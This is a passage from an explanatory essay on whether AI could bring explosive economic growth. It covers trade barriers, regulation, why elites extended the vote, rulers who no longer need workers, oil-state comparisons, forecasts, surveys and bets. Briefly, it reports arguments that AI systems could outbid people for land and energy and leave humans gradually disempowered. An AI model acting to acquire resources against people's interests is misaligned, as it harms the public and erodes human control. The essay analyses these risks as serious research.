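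The model assumes that the resisting area leaves its market open, but that area could impose tariffs, as India did to protect its mills. Tariffs would become more costly as the permissive country's goods got cheaper and better, but a government might still keep them for years. If enough large economies did this, the permissive country would have to sell mostly at home. It could still grow if its own people, firms and government wanted more output, so closed markets abroad are a smaller obstacle than missing supplies.

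Finally, other governments would have to tolerate the country's rise. After 15 years it would produce more than the rest of the world combined, and it could probably build a much larger military. Its rivals might copy it, as Japan's history suggests, and Davidson's argument depends on their doing so. They might also cut off its chip supply or attack its data centres while they were still stronger. In the growth equations, rivalry is a reason to adopt AI quickly, but it could also make the first ten years dangerous for a country that starts with 5% of GWP.

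## How AI could strengthen or weaken institutions

The permissive country in the last example keeps the same laws and government for 20 years while its output rises 190-fold. Its institutions would probably change well before the 20 years were over. AI could do much of the work of courts and ministries, which might remove some of the delays described so far. It could also make governments and employers less dependent on citizens and workers. If that dependence is the main reason ordinary people have rights and public services, ordinary people could lose both.

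### Cheaper administration and contracts

Chaudhri and colleagues propose turning regulations into a form that computers can process. Software would work out who has to do what under each rule, and with which exceptions. If a rule requires no judgement, a computer could apply it directly, for example by checking a payment against a list of sanctioned people. A bank could also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a regulator that a payment was legal without revealing the amount.

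Using AI to streamline regulation is still mostly a proposal, and the results so far are weak evidence of what AI can contribute. Virginia started a pilot in 2025 in which AI agents search the state's regulations for contradictions and redundant requirements. The state has reported a reduction in requirements, but Chaudhri and colleagues note that much of it came before the AI was in use. British Columbia has cut its requirements substantially since 2001 while keeping a public count of them, and one of the same researchers has linked those cuts to faster growth. In both places, the government's desire for fewer rules seems to have mattered more than a better way of finding rules to cut.

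Chaudhri and colleagues accept that computing tools alone are unlikely to reduce delays much. They suggest, among other things, that an application should count as approved if the agency has not replied by a deadline. That deadline would have to be set by law, though software could track it.

Cheaper paperwork would not affect growth much by itself. By the earlier estimate, AI that did all compliance work for free would save American firms at most about 2% of output. In an economy that grows only by building AI workers, that saving would raise growth from 30% to 30.6%. A larger gain would have to come from faster decisions and from projects that firms don't attempt today.

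Cheaper contracts could make some of these projects worthwhile. Suppose two firms would gain $10,000 from a deal, but lawyers would charge $15,000 to write the contract. The firms would give up on the deal. If AI could write the contract for $100, they would go ahead. They could also agree in advance to let an AI arbitrator settle disputes, although they would still need a court to make the loser pay. But people can often redesign a deal to avoid a bad court, as Acemoglu and Johnson argue, so many of the deals that AI would make cheaper may already happen in another form.

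Cheap legal work also helps people who want to stop a project. A resident who once needed a lawyer to challenge a data centre could file a detailed objection in an afternoon. If the number of objections triples and the court can hear only 10% more cases, the queue gets longer even though each document takes less time to write.

The gains could be larger in poor countries, where AI could keep land records and assess taxes for governments with few trained officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that AI officials would not take bribes or build up power of their own, as long as somebody controls them. But corruption often persists because it benefits the people in charge, who would also decide whether to install the AI and what it should overlook. An official who always obeys is also dangerous when the orders are bad. Human officials and soldiers sometimes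 refuse such orders, and rulers have to take this into account.

### Why elites gave up power

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, mostly to people who could be expected to tax the rich. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite agreed to this because the poor could threaten a revolution and had no reason to trust a promise of money.

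For example, suppose the average income is 100 and the poor, who make up nine-tenths of the population, earn 50 each. Taxes cannot exceed 40%, because above that rate people would move their work to where nobody could tax it. If the government taxed everyone at 40% and shared the proceeds equally, each poor person would have 70. A revolution would destroy 46% of the country's wealth, and the poor would share the rest, giving them 60 each.

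The elite can prevent a revolution by paying the transfers, but it will stop paying once the danger has passed. If the poor are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of five, they can expect 70 in those years and 50 in the others, an average of 54. They would do better to revolt while they can, so the elite has to give them the vote, which lets them set the taxes even in years when they can't revolt. If they could revolt in four years out of five, the transfers would raise their average to 66, and the elite could keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare state.

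Some of the history fits the theory well. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But the vote may also have been extended because the elite's values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but consider the threat of revolution the major factor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If they underestimate the role of values, democracy has a better chance of surviving after the threat has gone.

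AI could either raise or lower the threat of revolution. If machines took most of the work and the poor earned 10 each instead of 50, they would have much more to gain from a revolution, which would leave them worse off only if it destroyed more than 91% of the country's wealth. But the model assumes that every revolution succeeds, and a government with automated police and soldiers might be able to defeat any uprising. The threat therefore depends heavily on whether governments automate their security forces before or after most workers lose their wages.

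Existing democracies would first have to stop being democratic. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) add coups to the model. A coup disrupts the economy for a time but frees the rich from the taxes that voters impose. The rich are most tempted to stage one in very unequal countries, where voters choose high taxes, and during recessions, when there is less income to lose. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, lost its democracy to a coup in 1930, and regained and lost it twice more before 1983.

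Full automation would probably increase inequality, and workers without jobs could not use strikes to deter a coup. The paper suggests that democracies can protect themselves by spreading assets more equally in ways that are hard to reverse, for example through land reform or better education for the poor. Education would not help much if nobody paid for human skills, but distributing shares in AI companies might serve the same purpose as land reform. Such reforms can be dangerous while under way, because the rich may turn to a coup before they lose their assets. The paper gives the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

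Democracy could also be in danger long before machines do all the work. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

### When rulers no longer need workers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Kulveit and colleagues both argue that people would lose their influence if machines replaced them. Their shared argument has five steps:

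1. AI and robots do nearly all the work, so wages shrink to a small share of income.
2. Governments get most of their revenue from companies that own or use AI, and little from workers.
3. Machines also replace most soldiers, police officers and officials.
4. Rulers provide schools, fair courts and political rights largely because they need productive taxpayers, willing soldiers and public consent.
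5. Rulers who no longer need people therefore provide less, and people cannot force them to provide more.

People who expect explosive growth would find it hard to reject the claim about wages, since their own models imply it. The change in government revenue would probably follow, and it is easy to measure. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine would see a move towards the oil states' figures as evidence for their prediction. A government that depended on a few AI companies for revenue would also have good reason to listen to them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for capital has already increased the technology industry's interest in regulatory capture.

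Governments have more choice over whether AI replaces soldiers and police. A legislature could require human crews for weapons or human officers for arrests, though Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to make such rules hard to keep.

The claim about rulers' motives is the weakest. Drago and Laine themselves say that states came to care more about people partly because of moral change since the Enlightenment and partly because richer societies could afford to. AI would make generosity much cheaper. If output rose 20-fold and prices stayed the same, a government could give everyone today's average income for 5% of output, and even a ruler with little concern for the public might pay that. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, which would make food and housing expensive even in a very rich economy.

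Payments would also do little to restore people's influence. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens who live on government payments no longer support the state through their taxes, and the state gains power over them because it can stop paying. They could still vote, but elections would have to protect the public without strikes, tax revolts or disobedient soldiers, and no large democracy has had to rely on elections alone.

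### Are oil states a good comparison?

Drago and Laine compare future AI economies with countries that depend on oil or minerals, whose governments can neglect the public because they need little from it. Outcomes in such countries vary a great deal. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

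The figures come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Their explanation fits the theory of why elites extended the vote. If they are right, an oil state that could detect every revolt in advance would probably spend less on welfare, as Equatorial Guinea does.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample. Norway pays its oil profits into a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. It also depends on its workers, so its example cannot show how a government would behave if it didn't need any.

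Whether neglecting the public would slow growth is a separate question. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), model a country where business people either produce goods or try to grab a share of the resource income. They measure institutions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, grabbers get all the resource income, and at 1, producers get as much of it as grabbers do, so nobody gains by giving up production. Everyone produces if the quality of institutions is at least

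R / (R + P)

R is the country's resource income, and P is the total profit from production when everyone produces. If the two are equal, an institutional quality of 0.5 is enough. If R is nine times P, the country needs 0.9. Below the threshold, more resources make the country poorer because each person who switches from producing to grabbing buys less from other firms, which lowers those firms' profits and leads more people to switch.

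Mehlum and colleagues then studied growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. Their index of institutions combines ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government will seize property or break contracts. The table applies their estimates to a country whose resource exports are higher by 10% of national income.

| Quality of institutions | Change in yearly growth (percentage points) |
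|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.1 |

Only 15 of the countries reached 0.93, among them the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. The exact threshold is unreliable. It falls to about 0.6 if resources include only minerals. When Mehlum and colleagues leave out Africa, the effect of institutions is smaller and could be due to chance. The general pattern is more convincing because it holds when they control for education and ethnic divisions.

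This evidence supports only part of the comparison with AI. It suggests that income from resources harms growth where institutions are already weak, but Drago and Laine's argument also requires that such income make good institutions worse. In Mehlum and colleagues' data, resource wealth is only weakly related to the quality of institutions. Their follow-up, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), considers the possibility that resources do damage institutions, in which case badly governed countries would suffer twice. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. The record of oil states is therefore more worrying for autocracies than for long-established democracies.

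AI could be worse for institutions than oil because it could replace the guards and officials whom even an oil state has to keep loyal. It also doesn't run out, so rulers have less reason to prepare for a future in which they need people again. But oil stays in the ground however badly a country is run, while AI companies need constant investment in chips and power. If these companies compete with each other, their prices will fall and much of the gain will go to their customers, which leaves less income for rulers to seize. AI would be much more like oil if one company or ministry controlled the supply.

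### Growth under coercive rule

People could lose influence while the economy kept growing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which output rises quickly but serves human needs less and less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a large assumption if growth depends on the same institutions that would be getting worse.

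The Soviet Union grew quickly without secure private property. From 1928 the government forced peasants onto collective farms, held down consumption and invested heavily in steel, machinery and power stations, while millions of people moved from farms to factories. Millions of people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Western estimates put growth at roughly 5% a year from 1928 to 1940 and again in the 1950s, but by the early 1980s it had fallen to about 2%.

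Growth slowed partly because the country ran short of new workers. The stock of machines grew much faster than the workforce, so each new machine added less, as on the island when it had 400 machines and only 100 workers. Growth also slowed because Soviet managers had little reason to innovate. A manager who exceeded this year's target usually got a higher one next year, so it was safer to hide what the factory could do and avoid new methods that might interrupt production.

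AI workers would remove the labour shortage, so forced saving would raise growth much more. In an economy that grows only by building more AI workers, a government that doubled saving from 20% to 40% of output would also double growth, from 30% to 60%. The Soviet slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a coercive government could not achieve explosive growth. The Soviet Union's fast early growth does little to show that one could, because the country was copying technology that richer countries had already developed.

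AI managers could report honestly and try new methods without fear of a higher target, but the problem with incentives might remain, because somebody would still have to decide what the economy should make. Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. A government can delay this by buying the output, as the Soviet government did with steel and weapons. Such an economy could expand for a long time while producing little that anyone wants. Its growth would also be hard to verify. Official Soviet figures overstated growth, and the definition of explosive growth requires statistics as good as those of today's frontier economies.

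Private investors might accept less secure property rights than they do now. If saving a fifth of output produces growth of 30%, yearly output is 1.5 times the value of all machines, so the average machine earns back its price in about eight months. It could be worth buying even if the owner expected the government to seize it after a year. An investor with the same fear would not start a chip factory that takes four years to build. Weak property rights would therefore do the most harm to the slow, expensive projects that the supply of AI workers depends on.

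War would have to be frequent to prevent fast growth. An economy that grows by 30% a year could replace half its machines in under three years, as long as it could still build them. But if it lost half its machines every five years, its growth would average about 13% a year. Losing the few factories that make advanced chips could do more damage than losing half of everything else.

### Does explosive growth need a different regime?

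According to Hammond, present institutions cannot support growth that breaks through today's regulatory barriers, so anyone who expects such growth is implicitly predicting "massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime.

Hammond is right that a forecast of explosive growth is partly a political forecast. At 30% annual growth, output rises 3.7-fold in five years, the longest time a British parliament can sit. A six-year lawsuit would end in an economy almost five times as large as when it began. If neighbours can now delay a power line for years, sustaining such growth would require somebody to take that right away or persuade them not to use it.

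But governments can change such rights legally and pay for what they take. In the 1840s, the British Parliament passed hundreds of acts that let railway companies buy land from unwilling owners, who received compensation. Britain built much of its railway network within a few years without becoming a dictatorship. An economy that doubled every two and a half years could pay landowners and neighbours far more than they lost.

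Explosive growth may therefore need weaker rights for people who want to stop construction and strong rights for people who pay for it. A government would find it hard to provide both, because investors in a chip factory need to believe that it will leave them alone for a decade or more, just after watching it override people who objected to construction. England's Parliament solved a similar problem after 1688 by limiting the crown's power. Later kings had reason to respect those limits, because Parliament's supporters had defeated one king in the civil war of the 1640s and had just helped a Dutch army remove another.

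## How much confidence forecasts of explosive growth deserve

No growth equation gives the odds that a government will override people who object to construction and also keep its promises to people who pay for it. Forecasters have to judge such odds for themselves. Their probabilities of explosive growth run from far below 1% to about one half, partly because they are forecasting different events. It helps to keep three claims apart:

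- A frontier economy will soon grow by more than 10% a year, where "soon" means within 10 to 15 years.
- GWP will grow by at least 30% in some year of this century.
- Once growth has sped up, it will keep accelerating.

If AI spread slowly and GWP then jumped by 30% in 2075, someone who had bet against fast growth by 2040 would have been right, and so would someone who had forecast explosive growth by 2100.

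### Estimates for the whole century

In 2021 Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century above 30%, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI above one third. Multiplying the two gives a little more than 10%. Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth at about 50%, which implies a higher chance of explosive growth once widespread automation has happened. If widespread automation has an 80% chance of happening by 2100, for example, that chance is about 63%.

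AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that a 30% chance of advanced AI arriving now looks low. Raising that to 90%, while keeping the chance that advanced AI would lead to explosive growth at one third, gives a 30% chance of explosive growth. Laws, politics and slow adoption mainly affect the one-third estimate, and faster progress in AI does little to settle it.

Davidson also describes the "ignorance story", the view that unless we understand why growth rose so much in the past, we shouldn't rule out another rise. Income per person at the frontier has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while GWP growth has risen greatly over 10,000 years. Extending the short record gives continued growth of 2%, while extending the long one gives explosive growth within decades. Davidson gives some weight to both, but more to the short record for the near future, because its data are newer and better,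 and more to the long record for later in the century.

Distrusting growth models widens the forecast in both directions, since it leaves less reason to expect 30% growth but also less reason to be sure of 2%. Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible, because income growth has only stayed constant while the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years. With λ/φ at 0.32, research effort that grows by 4% a year eventually raises TFP by about 1.3% a year, and effort that grows by 1% raises it by only 0.3%. Population growth is slowing, so without AI researchers, future TFP growth may be closer to the lower figure. Growth also held steady at 2% in countries whose basic rules hardly changed. If AI upsets those rules, growth could rise above or fall below its old range.

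The lowest probabilities come from an expert survey that Davidson reviewed. Every expert was at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Bell curves fitted to their answers would put the probability of explosive growth far below 1%. But the question was about an average over roughly 80 years, and five years of 30% growth followed by 75 years of 2% growth average 3.6%, so an expert could have expected a short explosion and still given the same answer. The organisers also showed the experts growth rates only from 1900 to 2000, and did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

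### Giving weight to a model you distrust

Suppose a growth model gives an 80% chance of explosive growth, and a rival account, in which institutions decide the outcome, gives 10%. A forecaster who trusts both equally should say 45%. Giving the institutional account three-quarters of the weight lowers the forecast to 27.5%, while giving it only a quarter raises the forecast to 62.5%.

The result depends heavily on the 10%, and institutional theories rarely supply such a number. Someone who believes institutions decide everything, but also expects AI to give most countries faster courts and less corrupt ministries, might say 70% instead, and equal weights would then give 75%. So believing that institutions matter lowers the forecast only if there are also reasons to think they will hinder explosive growth.

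Readers can also count the same doubt twice. Erdil and Besiroglu reached their 50% estimate after considering regulation, bottlenecks and institutional accounts of history. A reader who combines it with a rival 10% because growth models ignore institutions is partly repeating a correction that Erdil and Besiroglu already made. They may have corrected too little, since they did not examine courts or public trust, but any further adjustment should cover only what they missed.

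An average can also hide what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 3% and 30% growth has an average forecast of 16.5%, but doesn't expect growth at that rate. A finance ministry that planned for 16.5% would be badly wrong either way. It would do better to consider both possibilities and identify early signs that would distinguish them.

### How growth could reach 15% by 2030

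Some people in the AI industry expect very fast growth soon. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to prepare for economic doublings in the 2030s. The Anthropic Institute, part of the same company, has published a more careful account, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three paths for the American economy without assigning them probabilities.

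| Scenario | Share of work tasks done with AI in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32.4% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI can help with or take over half of all work tasks by 2030, and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time. Multiplying the two shares gives the 30% in the table. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives 14% times 10%, or 1.4%, so AI use has to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. The scenario also assumes that AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it and replaces the worker nine times out of ten.

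These changes raise TFP 13% above its path without AI. Machines become more valuable as they take over more work, so investors supply 56% more capital. Most of the increase in GDP comes near the end of the period, so growth reaches 15.4% in the last twelve months.

Faster research contributes almost nothing to the 15.4%. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because new ideas take decades to accumulate and physical work slows research down. (The model takes rapid improvement in AI itself as given.) The 15.4% therefore reflects a one-time rise in the level of output that happens over a short period. The paper's equations imply that if AI did all cognitive work at practically no cost, every displaced worker found another job and capital stayed as cheap as today, output would end up about seven times as high as without AI, enough for roughly eight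 years of 30% growth. After that, growth would fall back unless machines took over physical work or research sped up much more than it does in this model.

The model includes several frictions that simpler growth models leave out. Firms adopt AI gradually, investors supply more capital only if its return rises, displaced workers struggle to change occupations (for example, from software engineer to electrician), and wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. The supply of capital matters most for output. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% higher than it would be without AI if investors respond weakly to higher returns, and 43% higher if they supply any amount of capital at today's return. Making wages very rigid instead of fully flexible reduces the gain only from 37% to 29%.

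The model leaves out politics, recessions, financial crises and catastrophes. Leaving out politics is a serious omission in the extreme scenario, where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and almost all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would make up what cognitive occupations lose, and say that no government has ever made transfers this large in response to technological change. Voters who did not expect to receive them would have good reason to demand limits on automation before 2030. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would make growth faster.

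Present data cannot rule out any of the three scenarios. A Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, finds that AI has had only a small effect on productivity growth so far. But all three scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a small effect now is what we should expect even if the extreme scenario is correct.

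### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not", although they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and describe a simple textbook model that produces it. In practice, they argue, double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

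1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines can make, and not on messy jobs, human company or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

Moll and Imas don't give probabilities for the five assumptions. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone can therefore find every step of an argument likely and still find its conclusion unlikely.

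The assumptions are probably not independent, however. Suppose there is an even chance that governments welcome AI, and that each assumption has a 95% chance of holding if they do and a 65% chance if they don't. Each still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to 44%, because if one holds, the others are more likely to hold too. Some assumptions may also make others less likely, which would lower the figure. For example, fast automation could reduce the wages that buyers live on.

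The multiplication is also misleading if growth can happen in another way. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 10% although AI is involved in only 30% of work tasks and research has barely sped up. Double-digit growth for a year or two therefore doesn't require economy-wide automation or explosive technological progress. Moll and Imas have a stronger case against a whole decade of such growth, because the gains from automating cognitive work would run out.

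Their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is growth of 4–5% a year, though they do not call it a forecast. They advise readers to think first about how much richer a country could become and then about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large in 15 years grows by 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as large after 30.

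Working out how large an economy would become at a forecast growth rate is a useful check on careless talk about growth, but intuitions about size can also be wrong. In 1979, most people would probably have called it absurd to suggest that China's economy could be 38 times as large within four decades. The exercise shows how large a change a forecast of double-digit growth implies, but not whether the forecast is false.

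Moll, but not Imas, has also bet against explosive growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above its earlier peak. That peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Andrew Ho staked another $200,000 on Moll's side against $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

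At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%. MacAskill's side gains on average if the true chance is higher, and Moll's if it is lower, so the odds don't show that anyone believes the chance is exactly 20%. If a dollar were worth half as much after a boom, because everyone was richer, the break-even probability would be one third. This adjustment matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

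MacAskill would narrowly win the bet in the extreme scenario. The scenario's 15.4% growth rate is continuously compounded, so GDP rises by nearly 17% over the year and GDP per person by about 16%. But the bet concerns one country and half the growth rate that counts as explosive. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager on the full threshold. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that in some year by 2043, either GWP or world energy consumption would exceed 130% of its previous peak.

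### Who would buy the output?

Most growth models assume that somebody buys whatever the economy produces. Moll and Imas question this in the third assumption on their list. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) also questions it in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, arguing that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, and companies might earn too little from them to keep developing AI.

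Suppose the island invests 20 of its 100 tonnes of output and consumes 80. In one year output grows by 30% and the islanders raise investment to 60% of output. Consumption falls from 80 tonnes to 52, and an inventor who sells to consumers loses about a third of the market. If output keeps growing by 30% a year, the consumer market is back to 80 tonnes within another two years, although it is now 40% of output instead of 80%.

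If inventors spend a fixed fraction of their consumer sales on research, halving consumption's share of output also halves research's share. Because this reduction is constant, it would delay an acceleration without stopping it. Research would become a bottleneck only if investment's share kept rising towards 100%, which would shrink research's share towards zero. Companies can also fund research by selling AI to other companies that use it to build machines, and governments can fund it from taxes. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the government pays for all research, so a shrinking consumer market cannot reduce it.

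Weak demand could also cause an ordinary recession. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, and capital income is 81% higher. If workers spend everything they earn and owners spend half, consumption is about 21% higher than without AI, while output is 32% higher. Firms then have to invest about 80% more than without AI, or some of the output stays unsold. Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback in which unemployed people buy less and firms then dismiss more workers.

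Whether investment can rise that much depends on lenders and shareholders. The largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending by $500 billion over 2026 levels, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The macroeconomists surveyed named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next American recession, though they most often expected that recession to start in 2029 or later. Such a crash could easily decide Moll's bet. It would matter much less by 2100, because governments and central banks would have decades to restore spending, perhaps by giving people shares in the machines.

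### What the surveys add

In the most detailed survey of opinion, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and members of the public about American growth for the Forecasting Research Institute. They also asked for forecasts that assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth in the five years to 2050.

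| Group | Overall forecast | With rapid AI progress | Typical range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The ranges run from the median low forecast to the median high forecast. Forecasters saw a 10% chance that growth would fall below their low forecast and a 10% chance that it would exceed their high one. Even if machines could do most human work by 2030, the typical economist saw only a one in ten chance of growth above 7% two decades later. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% is above the economists' median for rapid progress, so they are more optimistic than the typical economist.

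Survey respondents disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues told them to consider that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use, and many gave slow adoption or government policy as reasons for modest forecasts. Their forecasts therefore already include a judgement about factors that growth models leave out, and a reader who lowers them again to allow for institutions would count the same doubts twice.

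The averages are little help in judging extreme outcomes, because Karger and colleagues counted any growth above 10% as 10% when they combined everyone's probabilities into one distribution, although some experts had forecast far more. The sample is also small, with answers from 121 of the nearly 4,900 experts they contacted. The economists gave a 14% chance that a panel of experts would later choose rapid progress as the scenario that best described what happened. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced another of the institute's surveys, pointed out that this differs from the probability that the scenario happens, and the institute reworded its report.

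Other conventional forecasts are similar. The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected American growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year through 2029. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that in a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, roughly four out of five people in every group expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030. Simulations can give higher numbers. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth.

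The way a survey asks about growth makes a large difference to the forecast. Korinek and colleagues asked almost 11,000 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030, equivalent to an average of roughly 3.7% over the five years before 2030. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4% for those years. The two surveys had different samples, but many people seem to expect capable AI without expecting the growth that a standard model derives from it. They may be overlooking what their beliefs imply, or sensing obstacles that the model leaves out.

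Forecasters' past mistakes are a reason to discount some of these numbers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the progress of the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. This suggests that the 14% probability economists give to rapid progress is too low. But even if we treat rapid progress as certain, their median growth forecast for the years up to 2030 rises only from 2.5% to 3.3%. Most of the gap between 3% and 30% growth depends on beliefs about how economies respond to AI, and these comparisons cover only forecasts of AI progress.

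Forecasters who predict technology well can still be wrong about politics and the economy. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that the technical predictions in a well-known 2021 forecast of AI's next five years mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for bold forecasts about computers, argued around 2001 that the American economy could soon safely grow faster than 3.5% a year. Growth has since averaged only about 2%. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on permits, elections and property law as well as on technology, so they need wider ranges than forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

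### Which omitted factors matter for which claim

Suppose that without institutional obstacles, growth would first pass 10% in a year between 2031 and 2060, with each year equally likely. The chance of this happening by the end of 2040 would then be one third. If slow permits and slow adoption delayed everything by ten years, that chance would fall to zero, but the chance by 2100 would still be 100%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the same obstacle can decide a bet that ends in 2033 and barely affect a forecast for the century.

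Delays therefore matter most for whether growth exceeds 10% soon: the time firms need to reorganise, queues for grid connections, licensing laws, nervous investors and workers who need new jobs. These could prevent such growth in the near term without blocking AI permanently. Moll and Imas's scepticism about the next 10 to 15 years is well founded for this reason, although the extreme scenario shows that one or two years of such growth would require less than they assume. A 20% probability of 15% growth by 2033 looks high, because many slow steps would have to happen quickly within seven years.

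A single year of 30% growth would make a forecast of such growth this century true, so a one-time gain could be enough if it came fast. To prevent this, an obstacle would have to last for decades and cover most of the world economy, or restrict something that every fast-growing country needs, such as advanced chips. Political resistance, war and insecure property could do this. So could a heavy drag from taxes or rules, if the world ran short of land or energy before its growth became explosive. None of these obstacles is certain enough to justify a probability of 30% growth near zero, or unlikely enough to justify one near 100%. Estimates from 10% to 50% are reasonable, and the factors that growth models omit are a better reason for keeping the range wide than for choosing its lower end.

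Continued acceleration is much harder to defend, and none of the probabilities above applies to it. It requires increasing returns to persist as output multiplies, so a single essential input that cannot keep up could stop it. That input could be human approval, trustworthy courts or the attention of people who check AI's work, and nobody has measured how strongly output depends on these. Investors would also have to keep financing chip factories that take years to build, while laws and ownership changed faster than ever before. A decade of 30% growth would be only weak evidence that acceleration could continue, because automating existing work could produce most of that growth before the shortage of human judgement began to matter.
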